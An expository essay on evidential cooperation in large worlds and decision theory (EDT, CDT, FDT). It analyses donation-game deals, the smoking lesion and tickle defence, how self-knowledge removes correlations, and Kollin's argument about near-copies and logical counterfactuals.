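Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. They choose without communicating. Under the deal, Alice gives Bob the $5 and Bob transfers *x* dollars to Alice. Each thinks that following the deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it, so Alice expects to gain 0.5*x* − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − *x*. Both gain if *x* is between $2 and $2.50. With perfect correlation, both gain if *x* is between $1 and $5. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives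 each an expected gain of about $0.17.

Treutlein favours a different rule, the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have had without a deal. Applying this rule to the same expected gains gives a transfer of $2.25 from Bob. Oesterheld argues that everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions. Treutlein agrees that the cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum to leave no gains unclaimed. But he objects to setting the weights merely by putting the utility functions on a common scale, because this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise.

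It can also be unclear which of Bob's acts corresponds to Alice's when their situations differ this much. Finnveden addresses this by describing the choice more abstractly. Alice decides whether to follow a procedure of looking for a joint policy that every participant expects to gain from and then doing her part in it. Bob can make the same decision, whatever he is able to offer. Finnveden argues that her choice may be good evidence about his because the argument for following the procedure does not depend on anything specific to her position.

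The procedure fails when a smaller group can do better alone. In one of Finnveden's examples, *i* can press a button that takes $1 from *i* and $1 from *k* and gives $3 to *j*. Agent *j* has a matching button that benefits *i*. If both press, *i* and *j* gain $2 each and *k* loses $2. Agent *k* can pay $1 to give $1 each to *i* and *j*, and anyone can transfer money. If all three act, the total gain is $3, which is too little to leave *i* and *j* with at least $2 each and *k* with no loss. So *i* and *j* have good reason to leave *k* out, and *k* would rather nobody cooperated. At best, *k* might help in the hope that this is evidence that *i* and *j* will transfer money in return, which would reduce its loss.

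Treutlein calls a compromise stable if no group can make all its members better off by leaving, and shows that the Nash bargaining solution is sometimes unstable. He proves that a stable compromise always exists when utilities are sums of separate contributions and any group considering leaving expects the outsiders to choose, from the strategies that are efficient for them, the one that is worst for the group. If the outsiders would instead return to pursuing their own values, there may be no stable compromise.

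### When the evidence runs one way

One agent's choice can be evidence about another's without the reverse being true. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden considers three agents, A, B and C, who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others, or pay for both gifts. A's choice is evidence about B's, B's is evidence about C's, and C's is evidence about A's, with a shift of 0.5 in each case. There is no evidence in the reverse direction, so B's choice is not evidence about A's, and the same holds for the other two pairs.

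A should benefit C. To see why, consider what each gift indicates about B, whose position is one step further round the circle:

- If A sends money to B, this is evidence that B sends money to C. A gains nothing from that and loses $1.
- If A sends money to C, this is evidence that B sends money to A. A expects 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

By the same reasoning, B benefits A and C benefits B. Each agent helps the one whose choice is evidence about its own, and is helped by the one its own choice is evidence about. Finnveden assumes here that no agent predicts another's choice, so all the evidence comes from similarity.

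Such one-way evidence can arise when the agents have different information. In another of Finnveden's examples, the agents form a circle, and before deciding, each learns whether the neighbour on her right gave. Since she already knows a good deal about what that neighbour did, her own choice adds little evidence about it. Her choice is still good evidence about what the neighbour on her left does, because she has learned nothing about him.

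Finnveden adds, citing Oesterheld, that these arrangements need a closed circle or an infinite line. In a finite line whose members know their positions, the last agent's choice is not evidence about anyone else's, so she does not give. The agent before her can foresee this and has nothing to gain by giving. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, so nobody gives.

The direction of the evidence also affects what an agent should find out. Suppose each of the three links in the original circle is independently either perfect or absent, with a 50% chance of each. An agent can pay $0.10 to learn whether a particular link exists. Each agent chooses a policy in advance for what to check and how to respond.

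A might check the link from A to B, since that link is its only reason to give. If A gives only when the link exists, its expected payment falls from $1 to $0.50. But if B follows the matching policy, it gives only when the link from B to C exists, which halves A's expected winnings from $1.50 to $0.75. A's expected gain therefore falls from $0.50 to $0.25, before subtracting the fee.

A does better to check the link from C to A, and still pays only half the time. B's matching policy is to check the link from A to B, so B gives exactly when A's choice was evidence about B's. A expects $1.50 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.90.

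### Is there a correct shift?

The discussion so far has assumed the size of the shift, but two evidential theorists may disagree about it, and perhaps nothing could show which of them is right. Suppose B runs a deterministic program that is too complicated for A to work through. A's uncertainty about whether B will give is then uncertainty about the result of a computation. A's estimate of the shift depends on both P(B gives ∣ A gives) and P(B gives ∣ A keeps), but A will perform only one of the two acts. If A gives, what B does may support or undermine A's estimate of the first probability, while the second is about a case that never arises. Two agents could therefore agree on every mathematical and empirical fact they can check and still disagree about the shift.

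This could prevent a deal that both would welcome. Suppose A considers committing to cooperate but doesn't, because its rules of thumb for predicting programs lead it to expect a bad response from B. B, however, estimates that it would have cooperated in response. Because A never made the commitment, it has no occasion to correct its mistake, if it is one, and may repeat it with the next partner.

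An evidential theorist can reply that agents don't estimate each conditional probability from scratch. They use general rules, which can also be tested on cases that do arise. If a rule has predicted the behaviour of many other programs well, that is some reason to trust it about an act that A won't perform. People who disagree could compare how well their rules have predicted, or combine the rules and keep those that do best. An agent could also occasionally act at random to test an option it would otherwise never try, although that could disrupt existing cooperation.

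The reply works well for an exact copy, because any sensible set of rules implies that two runs of the same program on the same input give the same output. The reply is less convincing for a distant agent with an unfamiliar design, where sensible rules may still give different answers. Isolated agents can't compare records or see how a partner responds to an experiment. A has to estimate the shift and also guess how B would estimate it.

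### Are like-minded agents the most correlated?

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that humans can use ECL to decide what to do. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

Intuitively, when two agents reason alike, the most likely explanation is often a common origin, such as similar genes, upbringing or design. A common origin also tends to produce similar values. The agents whose decisions most closely match A's may therefore be mainly agents with whom A has nothing to trade.

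In the donation game, this changes the condition for giving. Let *q* again be the share of agents with B's values, *d* the shift for each of them, and *e* the shift for each agent with A's values. In a very large population, A should give if 3*qd* > (1 − *q*)*e*. The earlier threshold of a quarter assumed that *d* and *e* were equal. If the two groups are the same size, A should give only if *d* is more than a third of *e*. A should therefore keep if its choice is ten times better evidence about agents with A's values than about agents with B's.

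Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* contains a partial reply. Alice wants as many paperclips as possible, and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob wants staples, and in his world paperclips and staples both cost $6. Each thinks that cooperating makes the other only 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate. If they are the only two agents, a deal is worthwhile only if the product of both sides' probability shifts and benefit-to-cost ratios exceeds 1. Here the product is 0.1 × 6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.06, so no deal is worthwhile.

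Suppose the universe contains huge numbers of agents like Alice and just as many like Bob, and that each agent's cooperation makes like-minded agents 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Almost all of the loss to Alice's values now comes from other agents like her, whose choices are only weakly correlated with hers. Finnveden therefore divides the product by the 20-point shifts among agents like Alice and among agents like Bob, which gives 0.06 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5. A deal is possible even though agents are twice as strongly correlated with like-minded agents as with the other group. For every paperclip that someone like Alice gives up, someone like Bob must make between two and three.

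So in a large enough universe, weak correlations don't undermine the case for giving if they are all weaker by the same factor. Dividing all four shifts by ten, for example, would leave the result at 1.5. The case does depend on how much weaker the correlations are between agents with different values, and Finnveden expects them to be weaker. A sufficiently valuable gift can make up for this difference. Suppose the two groups are equally large and like-minded agents are ten times as strongly correlated. A gift worth three times what the giver gives up is then too small, but one worth a hundred times as much, as in Oesterheld's example of the agents who care about suffering and art, is more than enough.

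Even then, A has to know whose values to benefit. The agents who reason like A but want something else may be a minority with values quite unlike those of most agents in the universe. If A guesses wrong, it gives up its unit for values that none of its potential partners hold, and agents who reason like A are likely to make similar mistakes.

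## When self-knowledge removes the evidence

How much A's choice reveals about B's depends on what A already knows, including what it knows about itself. A fact *D* screens off A's act from B's if, once A knows *D*, the act gives no further evidence about B:

P(B gives ∣ A gives, *D*) = P(B gives ∣ A keeps, *D*).

The shift is then zero, and EDT recommends keeping, just as CDT does.

Suppose A and B share a disposition. Either both are generous or both are selfish, with equal probability. A generous agent gives with probability 0.9 and a selfish one with probability 0.1, and the two choices are otherwise independent. If A doesn't know its disposition, its giving would make it 90% likely that both agents are generous. B then gives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If A keeps, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The scores under EDT are these:

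| What A knows | P(B gives ∣ A gives) | P(B gives ∣ A keeps) | Score for giving | Score for keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its disposition | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| It is generous | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| It is selfish | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

If A learns that it is generous, it has good news about B and no longer has a reason to give. Whichever disposition it discovers, giving lowers its payoff by 1.

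A has to know its disposition quite well before this happens. If A is 90% sure that it is generous, the shift is still 0.39, which is above the threshold of a third. At 95% the shift is 0.25, so A should keep. The shift falls below the threshold at about 92%.

### The smoking lesion

Evidential theorists themselves appeal to screening off to answer a well-known objection to EDT. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* presents the philosopher Andy Egan's version of the objection. Susan believes that smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because a condition, the lesion, tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would rather smoke, whether or not she gets cancer. Most people think that she should, and CDT implies the same. EDT seems to imply that she should abstain, because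 smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

Ellery Eells in 1982 and Ahmed in 2014 replied with the "tickle defence". The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. Susan can notice this desire, the "tickle", before she chooses. The desire is evidence that she has the lesion, but once she knows about it, smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT permits smoking. Ahmed assumes that the lesion affects her choice only through her present desires and beliefs, and that she knows these well enough. He adds that EDT uses an agent's own conditional probabilities rather than statistical frequencies. Smokers in general may have more cancer, but Susan knows things about herself that are not reflected in the statistics. Oesterheld reviewed the arguments for this defence in 2022.

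The defence is a problem for anyone who also wants A to give. The shared disposition explains both A's gift and B's, as the lesion explains both Susan's smoking and her cancer. If Susan's craving screens off her smoking from the cancer, then A's generous impulse should screen off its giving from B's. An evidential theorist who recommends both that Susan smoke and that A give needs a link between A and B that A cannot discover by noticing what it wants.

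*Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes agents who cannot use the tickle defence. Half of a population of robots like smoking and gain 10 units from it, while the rest lose 1 unit if they smoke. A hunter has a list of the robots who like smoking and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke, so each loses 100 units. A robot uses its preferences to calculate which act is best, but the part of it that forms beliefs can learn about those preferences only from what the robot does.

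Suppose all the robots follow EDT and occasionally smoke at random. Those who like smoking end up doing it only 1.5 times as often as the others. At that ratio, smoking raises a robot's probability of being on the list from 50% to 60%. The added risk lowers its expected utility by 10 units, which cancels the pleasure of smoking. A robot following CDT would smoke and would be no more likely to die.

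One commenter thinks the robots' design is at fault. A robot that likes smoking allows for the possibility that it doesn't like smoking, but still counts the pleasure of smoking when it scores that possibility. The commenter constructs another case in which the same design makes CDT go wrong.

Robots like these would be good partners in the donation game, because they could not detect a generous disposition in themselves and so would not lose the evidence it provides. But the same ignorance makes them give up smoking without any benefit. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* also considers the idea that EDT and CDT would lead to the same choices for an ideal agent who could condition on every input to its decision. If that is right, the evidential case for trade depends on agents not knowing themselves fully.

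### What A might know about itself

Treutlein and Oesterheld argued in 2018 that a cause can influence a rational agent's act by changing the agent's beliefs, desires or decision algorithm. The tickle defence assumes that agents know their beliefs and desires, but they may know much less about their algorithm. How much evidence A loses therefore depends on what it learns about itself.

If A learns its own motives, it loses any evidence about B that came from their similar motives, as in the disposition example, but keeps the evidence that comes from their similar reasoning. In a large universe, this loss could even help A trade. DiGiovanni's worry was that A's choice may be much better evidence about agents who share its values than about agents who don't. If part of that difference comes from a temperament that tends to accompany A's values, learning its own temperament makes A's correlations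 with the two groups more equal.

Suppose instead that A learns that it follows EDT, and is sure that B does too. A still doesn't know what EDT recommends, because that depends on the size of the shift, which A is still working out. A's conclusion is therefore still evidence about B's. If A reasoned that agents who follow EDT give, so B will give and A can safely keep, B could reason the same way, and then agents who follow EDT wouldn't give.

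This requires B to be thinking about the problem in a similar way. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* imagines two similar agents, only one of whom adopts ECL. That agent's reasoning about the correlation between them may be enough to break it. The agent needs a correlation that still holds when it takes its own current reasoning into account. The commenter suspects that, in practice, finding one would look much like the mutual modelling in a reciprocity-based deal.

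Knowing its source code doesn't immediately remove A's evidence either. Even a short program can take a long time to run, and A may have no faster way to find out what its code will do than to run it, which amounts to deciding. Some proposed designs also include a "chicken rule", which makes the agent do the opposite of anything it proves it will do, so a consistent agent with this rule cannot prove in advance what it will do. But if A is powerful enough to compute B's act, it loses its evidence in a different way.

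A may also know its reasons for a particular act, which can undermine a broader commitment. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* expresses optimism that agents with very different options can still make the same abstract choice. Each can commit to doing its best from then on for the combined values of the agents it cooperates with. The collection argues that this commitment would occur to many agents, that they can make it, and that they are in similar enough positions when they consider it.

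A commenter replies that intending to help others in future is not the same as making one's future self do it. Suppose a woman forms this intention and later gets a chance to do something that is much better for other values than for her own. She takes it, but she knows that she decided on the spot, not from a settled policy of maximising everyone's values. The commenter thinks this knowledge screens off her act from whether she was committed earlier, so the act is evidence about agents facing a similar concrete choice but no longer evidence that agents in her earlier position made the commitment.

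She could try to influence her later self in cruder ways, such as spending time among people with different values. The commenter is wary of changing one's values irreversibly on the basis of such a complicated argument. The more specific the method, the fewer agents are likely to face the same choice, and the method may still fall well short of the full commitment.

This objection seems right about people, who can rarely bind themselves so thoroughly. It is weaker against an agent that can rewrite its own goals, because the agent's later acts would result from the commitment. Such an agent's choice needs to be evidence about others only when it commits.

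### Before deliberation ends

An evidential theorist can reply that even if A knows every input to its deliberation, including its motives, theory and code, it doesn't yet know what it will conclude. If B reasons as A does, A's conclusion is still evidence about B's. Some philosophers go further and deny that people can assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, assumes that they can.

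Eells believed that self-knowledge could remove this evidence too. As Huttegger explains, Eells called a proposition about an agent's own beliefs and desires a "metatickle". He assumed that anything that causes a rational person's act does so by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. Once she knows what these are, she learns nothing more from the act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that the beliefs and desires that matter are those the agent has at the *end* of deliberation. He claimed that a prisoner who has reached a decision already knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as she will after acting. On this view, an agent who follows EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and A keeps its unit.

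Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation may never reach that point. His model of Newcomb's problem also works for the donation game. Let *g* be A's probability that it will give. It rises while giving has the higher expected utility and falls while keeping does. Following Eells and Jeffrey, Skyrms assumed that the evidence vanishes as the agent becomes certain of either act. Suppose the shift is 4*g*(1 − *g*), which is 1 when A is evenly undecided and 0 when it is certain. Giving then has the higher expected utility when *g* is between about 9% and 91%. If *g* starts at 50%, it rises until it reaches about 91%. Above that, the shift is too small to favor giving, so *g* falls back. If *g* starts below about 9%, A becomes certain that it will keep.

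So an agent who starts out undecided may get stuck leaning strongly towards giving. Huttegger thinks Skyrms was wrong to assume that evidence disappears only as the agent becomes certain what she will do. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation, even if she remains undecided. She then ends up taking both boxes from almost every starting point. He accepts that EDT and CDT can still disagree if she expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

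Whether the two probabilities should converge depends on what connects A and B. If B is an exact, deterministic copy of A, they should not. A may know all its motives and every line of its code, and be 99% sure that it will give, but if it keeps, B keeps too, even if A changes its mind at the last moment. The shift therefore stays at 1, and A should give. Huttegger notes that when the conditional probabilities stay fixed, evidential deliberation almost always leads to taking one box. Only the final result of A's deliberation could screen off A's act from B's, and A doesn't have that result until it has finished deciding.

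Occasional errors by the copies make little difference. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of accidentally doing the opposite of what it concluded, giving still has the higher expected utility unless A is more than about 99.5% sure what its conclusion will be.

When two agents are only loosely similar, self-knowledge can remove most of the evidence that one's choice gives about the other's. The shared-disposition example shows this if we add a 20% chance that B reasons so much like A that it makes the same choice. Otherwise B's choice depends on the disposition as before. If A doesn't know the disposition, its choice to give rather than keep raises the probability that B gives by 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.712, so A gives. If A learns that it is generous, B gives with probability 0.92 if A gives and 0.72 if A keeps. The difference is then only 0.2, so A keeps.

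Since shifts add up across agents, two such partners would be enough to make giving worthwhile. So in a large universe, A may still have reason to give after learning a lot about itself. But it needs grounds to think the remaining correlation exists. If A traces its conclusion to an argument it once read or a quirk of its design, the conclusion may be evidence only about agents with that history or design.

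### Whether to look

Finnveden shows that an evidential decision theorist should often seek evidence about correlations, even though self-knowledge can destroy a worthwhile deal. Suppose two agents play the donation game in dollars, and the correlation between their choices is equally likely to produce a shift of 0.5 or 0.1. The average shift is 0.3, so paying without checking has an expected value of 0.3 × $3 − $1 = −$0.10. If both check and pay only when the shift is 0.5, each expects 0.5 × (0.5 × $3 − $1) = $0.25, so checking is worthwhile if it costs each of them less than that.

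Finnveden also proves that, under certain conditions, new evidence doesn't change the size of the shift on average. The agent may learn that a link is stronger or weaker than it thought, but new evidence doesn't predictably weaken the link. The proof assumes that nothing an agent observes is correlated with the other's choice, apart from the agent's own choice and its effects. A's disposition breaks this assumption, because A is more likely to find that it is generous if B gives. In the original disposition example, the shift falls from 0.64 to zero when A looks at its disposition, whatever A finds. Finnveden's result therefore doesn't cover the self-knowledge that the tickle defence relies on.

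An agent's knowledge of her own choice also removes the evidence. In Finnveden's example, Alice estimates how much evidence Carol's choice gives about her own, because that affects whether she should help Carol. If Alice takes into account what she has just chosen, her estimate is always zero, because she is already certain of her choice whatever Carol does. Finnveden says Alice should leave that knowledge out of the estimate.

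Suppose A and B can each decide whether to look at their own disposition. If both look, both keep and end with nothing, whereas each ends with 2 if neither looks and both give. Let *s* be the amount by which A's choice to give without looking raises the probability that B does the same. Giving without looking is then worth 3*s* − 1 more to A than looking and keeping, so A should avoid looking if *s* is above a third. Finnveden agrees that an updateful evidential agent can have reason to avoid information that would break a useful correlation or reveal too much about the agent's bargaining position.

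Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and this looks like an example. The same reasoning could lead Susan to ignore her cravings, if she could, and then abstain. But if everyone in her position did this, just as many would have the lesion, whereas everyone in A's position would end with 2 instead of 0 if they all gave without looking. A causal theorist will answer that A's own decision still causes none of this.

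An agent who can design her successor may not need to stay ignorant. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice and Bob each choose a machine to play a game in which each player can pay $1 to send the other $10. One machine follows a version of updateless EDT, and the other always keeps its dollar. If both choose the first machine, the machines' choices will almost certainly match. But Alice thinks her choice of machine is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his machine will do, so she picks the machine that keeps its dollar, even though the other machine would have had reason to pay.

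Finnveden argues that an evidential agent wants her successor to benefit the agents she was correlated with when she designed it, and to keep learning who they were, rather than to cooperate on the basis of its own correlations. The successor can then learn about its own disposition without losing its reason to help those agents.

An updateful agent who can't redesign herself has less use for such evidence, because her later self will act on the correlations that hold later, whatever she wants now. Finnveden concludes that she should mostly seek evidence that bears on both her present and later correlations. Her later self won't act on evidence that bears only on the present ones, and she has no reason now to want her later self to have evidence that bears only on the later ones.

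## Functional decision theory and logical dependence

If A gives only because giving is good evidence about B, A may lose its reason to give by learning more about itself. Functional decision theory (FDT) instead bases the deal on A and B computing the same function. If they do, their conclusions must match, whatever A knows about its own motives.

### Two calculators

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this relation with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other also reads 7336, even if the calculators have different designs. Neither display affects the other, but both depend on the value of the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, also known as logical dependence. It holds whenever two physical systems compute the same function.

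The calculators do not need a shared history to agree. Those on Earth have many common causes, but if people and aliens discovered arithmetic separately, their calculators would still agree. Agents in distant parts of the universe may likewise have no common ancestor or designer.

Many correlations do not involve subjunctive dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Causal dependence, however, is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would write something else if the display were different.

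Errors weaken the dependence but do not remove it. A cosmic ray might strike one calculator and change its answer, and a predictor might use an imperfect model of the agent. In both cases, the outputs still match except where an error occurs.

### The procedure in the donation game

A functional decision theorist thinks of her decision as the output of a function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Let F be the output of A's function in the donation game, and let B be an exact copy of A. A then decides as follows:

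1. A builds a model of the world in which F is a variable. A doesn't know F's value yet, just as one can write down a sum before working it out.
2. A draws an arrow from F to everything that computes F or accurately models it. Here that means A's own act and B's act.
3. A sets F to "give" and follows the arrows. Both agents give, so A ends with 2.
4. A sets F to "keep" and follows the arrows again. Both agents keep, so A ends with 0.
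5. A compares the two results and gives.

A's model contains a variable for the result of the calculation A is carrying out. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless, because a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to construct a program that contains an accurate description of itself. A causal decision theorist uses almost the same procedure but sets the variable for A's physical act, which has no arrow to B's act.

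If a predictor uses a model of A's function, an arrow also runs from F to the predictor. If B gives only when it predicts that A gives, the scores are the same as under EDT, and B's model again has to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

A may also be unsure whether B runs A's function. Suppose B does so with probability *s*, and otherwise gives with a probability *p* that is independent of F. Then giving scores 3*s* + 3(1 − *s*)*p* − 1 and keeping scores 3(1 − *s*)*p*, so giving is better if *s* is above a third.

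### How the reasoning differs from EDT's

EDT also favours giving to an exact copy, but for a different reason. When an evidential decision theorist conditions on giving, even her beliefs about her own character and upbringing may change. A functional decision theorist changes only F and whatever depends on F.

So the functional scores don't depend on how likely A thought it was to give. Conditioning is harder when A is certain of its choice, because the other act then has probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability is undefined for such an act. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an evidential agent who is certain she will do something must do it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that many writers deny that such probabilities are undefined, and he sees no reason why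 an undefined score should lose to a defined one.

EDT and FDT recommend different actions when A and B share a disposition but not a computation. In the earlier example of generous and selfish agents, EDT recommends giving as long as A doesn't know its disposition. Under FDT, setting F to "give" doesn't make either agent more generous, so the probability that B gives stays at 0.5. Giving scores 0.5 and keeping scores 1.5, so FDT recommends keeping.

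For the same reason, a functional decision theorist smokes in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion doesn't compute or model what she will do, so she holds her risk of cancer fixed. FDT can therefore recommend both that Susan smoke and that A give to its copy, which is hard for an evidential theorist.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this distinction by imagining a causal decision theorist who is offered two binding contracts. One takes effect before the prediction in Newcomb's problem and commits her to taking one box, and the other takes effect before the cancer spreads and commits her to not smoking. She would accept the contract about the boxes and reject the one about smoking, which suggests that predictors and lesions differ in a way that matters. But the argument doesn't extend to the donation game. A causal decision theorist would reject a contract there too, because a contract that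 A signs has no effect on an isolated copy.

EDT and FDT disagree in XOR Blackmail even when the agent knows herself well. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* describes a version with an infallible psychologist who knows whether a rumour of termites is true. Termites would cost the agent far more than $1,000. The psychologist sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites, so under EDT she pays. Under FDT, her decision affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so she refuses.

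Someone who follows FDT therefore doesn't make sacrifices that are only evidence of a good outcome and do nothing to bring it about. But she also gives up deals with agents who merely resemble her in temperament or background, and these may be most of the partners an evidential decision theorist hopes to trade with in a large universe.

### What if the function had a different output?

Suppose A's function outputs "give". The statement that it outputs "keep" is then false in the same way that 6288 + 1048 = 7337 is false. To evaluate keeping, A has to work out what would happen if this mathematical falsehood were true. Claims of this kind are called logical counterfactuals, and there is no accepted theory of which ones are correct.

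Classical logic doesn't help, because anything follows from a contradiction. Barnett suggests that, on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, whatever follows logically from an output of the agent's function depends subjunctively on that output. He shows that this would ruin the theory. In the donation game, A could suppose that F is "keep", which contradicts the fact that F is really "give", and derive from the contradiction that B gives anyway. Keeping would then score 3, so A should keep, but A could derive any other score in the same way.

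Schwarz adds that beliefs revised in this way would no longer obey the laws of probability. A would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that F is "give", while also being certain that F is "keep". Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected-utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference and belief, also covers FDT, but the theorem assumes that the revised beliefs are still coherent.

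He also asks whether A, when supposing that the function outputs "keep" in this problem, should hold fixed the function's answers to the many other decision problems it answers. If not, A might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap and call it the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output. In their formal version of the theory, they assume that she already has a correct diagram of what depends on what.

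The comparison with mathematicians is only partly reassuring. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture holds is considering something that might be true. While it deliberates, A may be in the same position, but it still needs a rule for what to change and what to hold fixed when it supposes each answer.

MacDermott and colleagues identify a related problem about evidence. We can discover causal effects by assigning acts at random, but we have no comparable method for logical dependence. They conclude that we cannot yet say, even in principle, how an agent could find out what FDT requires it to know. An ordinary experiment wouldn't work. An experimenter could force A to keep its unit, but this would change A's act without changing F. If she instead installed a new program on both agents' machines, they would be running a different function.

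Perhaps A should ask what would happen if it *did* run a different function, which is at least possible. Barnett favours this approach and reads the twin dilemma as saying that the twin runs the same function as the agent, whichever function that is. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the agent must still imagine every predictor of its actual function responding as if that function had behaved differently, so the original problem returns.

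Barnett's reading seems natural if someone made B by copying A, because a different A would have produced a different B. It is less helpful if B arose independently in a distant galaxy and happens to run the same function. If A had run a different function, B would presumably still have run its own. A would need a reason to assume that the two functions would still match, and logical dependence was supposed to provide that reason.

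Defenders of FDT also argue that causal decision theorists must imagine impossible things, such as the agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, saying that when a causal theorist considers what would happen if she took one box, she imagines that her decision function outputs "one box". *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 post criticising FDT, adds that CDT never requires her to imagine initial conditions that determine one act while she performs another. These replies answer the charge in ordinary cases, but they don't remove the difficulty, discussed earlier, that causal theorists have with exact, deterministic copies.

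### Kollin's near-copies

Even if someone solved these problems, FDT might recommend giving only to exact copies. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, points out that real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory. They estimate expected utilities from random samples, use rules of thumb for planning and run out of computing time. Two agents who try to follow FDT will probably do so in slightly different ways, and so run different algorithms.

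Kollin represents the ideal theory and each agent's approximation of it as separate variables, with arrows from the ideal theory to both approximations. When A sets the output of its own approximation to "give", B's output does not change, because no arrow connects the two approximations. Keeping is therefore better than giving by 1, as it is under CDT.

Suppose each agent independently does what the ideal theory recommends with probability 0.9, and A thinks it equally likely that the ideal recommends giving or keeping, because it has not worked out which. The probabilities are the same as in the shared-disposition example, with the ideal theory replacing the disposition, so the results are the same too. A gives if it conditions on its own output and keeps if it intervenes on it, so a functional decision theorist has no more reason to give when the agents share an ideal than when they share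 a disposition.

One of several responses Kollin considers is that A might think there is some chance that B uses exactly the same approximation. This chance has to be above a third in the donation game, and Kollin thinks it is far too small, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the link.

The agents might also follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, such as a prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in harder ones. Kollin replies that they would have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in exactly the same place. This reply depends on treating a decision theory as a single table of answers, so that any difference makes it a different theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares intervene on the output for one input, so a functional theorist could say that only the part of the computation that determines the answer to this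 problem has to match. Kollin answers that real situations are too messy for agents to apply the ideal exactly.

Alternatively, each agent could reason as if it were running the ideal theory itself, and so count the other's approximation as dependent on its choice. Kollin argues that this fails when both agents do it. Each imagines that it is an ideal reasoner whose partner only believes itself to be one. It expects the partner to give, because the partner thinks it faces another ideal reasoner. Both agents therefore keep, each trying to take advantage of the other.

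The argument is weaker against deals with a predictor. If B tries to model A instead of following the same ideal, B's model depends on A's actual algorithm, including its shortcuts. Kollin accepts that there is a good case for taking one box from such a predictor. So functional decision theory may give agents who model each other a reason to trade, even if it gives none to near-copies who merely think alike. Each agent's model then has to include the other's model of it, and FairBot's use of proof is one way to handle that.

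A commenter on Kollin's post thinks he takes the diagrams too literally. On this view, people add variables for computations because these help predict what happens when an agent decides, and different agents may draw different diagrams. A could then use one variable for itself and a near-copy if this predicts their behaviour well. But the theory would need a rule for how good the prediction has to be, because otherwise a theorist could draw whichever diagram gives the verdict she wants.

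### Conditioning on the output

Kollin prefers to replace logical counterfactuals with logical conditional probabilities. A asks how likely B is to give, given that A's own algorithm outputs "give", instead of asking what *would* happen if it did. A is still uncertain about the result of its own calculation, and each possible result is evidence about the results of similar calculations. A can therefore give to a near-copy if the correlation is strong enough.

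Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar evidential version of their theory. They didn't adopt it because they had no formal definition of conditional probabilities for false logical statements. Kollin's proposal therefore still needs a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty, but not a separate account of which facts depend on which.

Kollin's version then differs little from EDT in the donation game. Unless A fails to carry out its algorithm's output, its act shows what that output was, so conditioning on the act or the output gives the same scores. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that it doesn't matter whether an evidentialist thinks of herself as choosing for one body or for every instance of an algorithm, because evidence about one is evidence about the other. The main remaining difference is that Kollin's version is updateless.

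MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They find that the two seem to disagree only in problems that philosophers suspect are ill-defined, such as the smoking lesion. The lesion doesn't trouble Kollin, who thinks Susan should smoke if she knows her own desires well enough for the tickle defence to work, and has no real choice to make if she doesn't. He is less sure about Troll Bridge, a logical analogue of the lesion, where most people think the counterfactual version gives the right answer.

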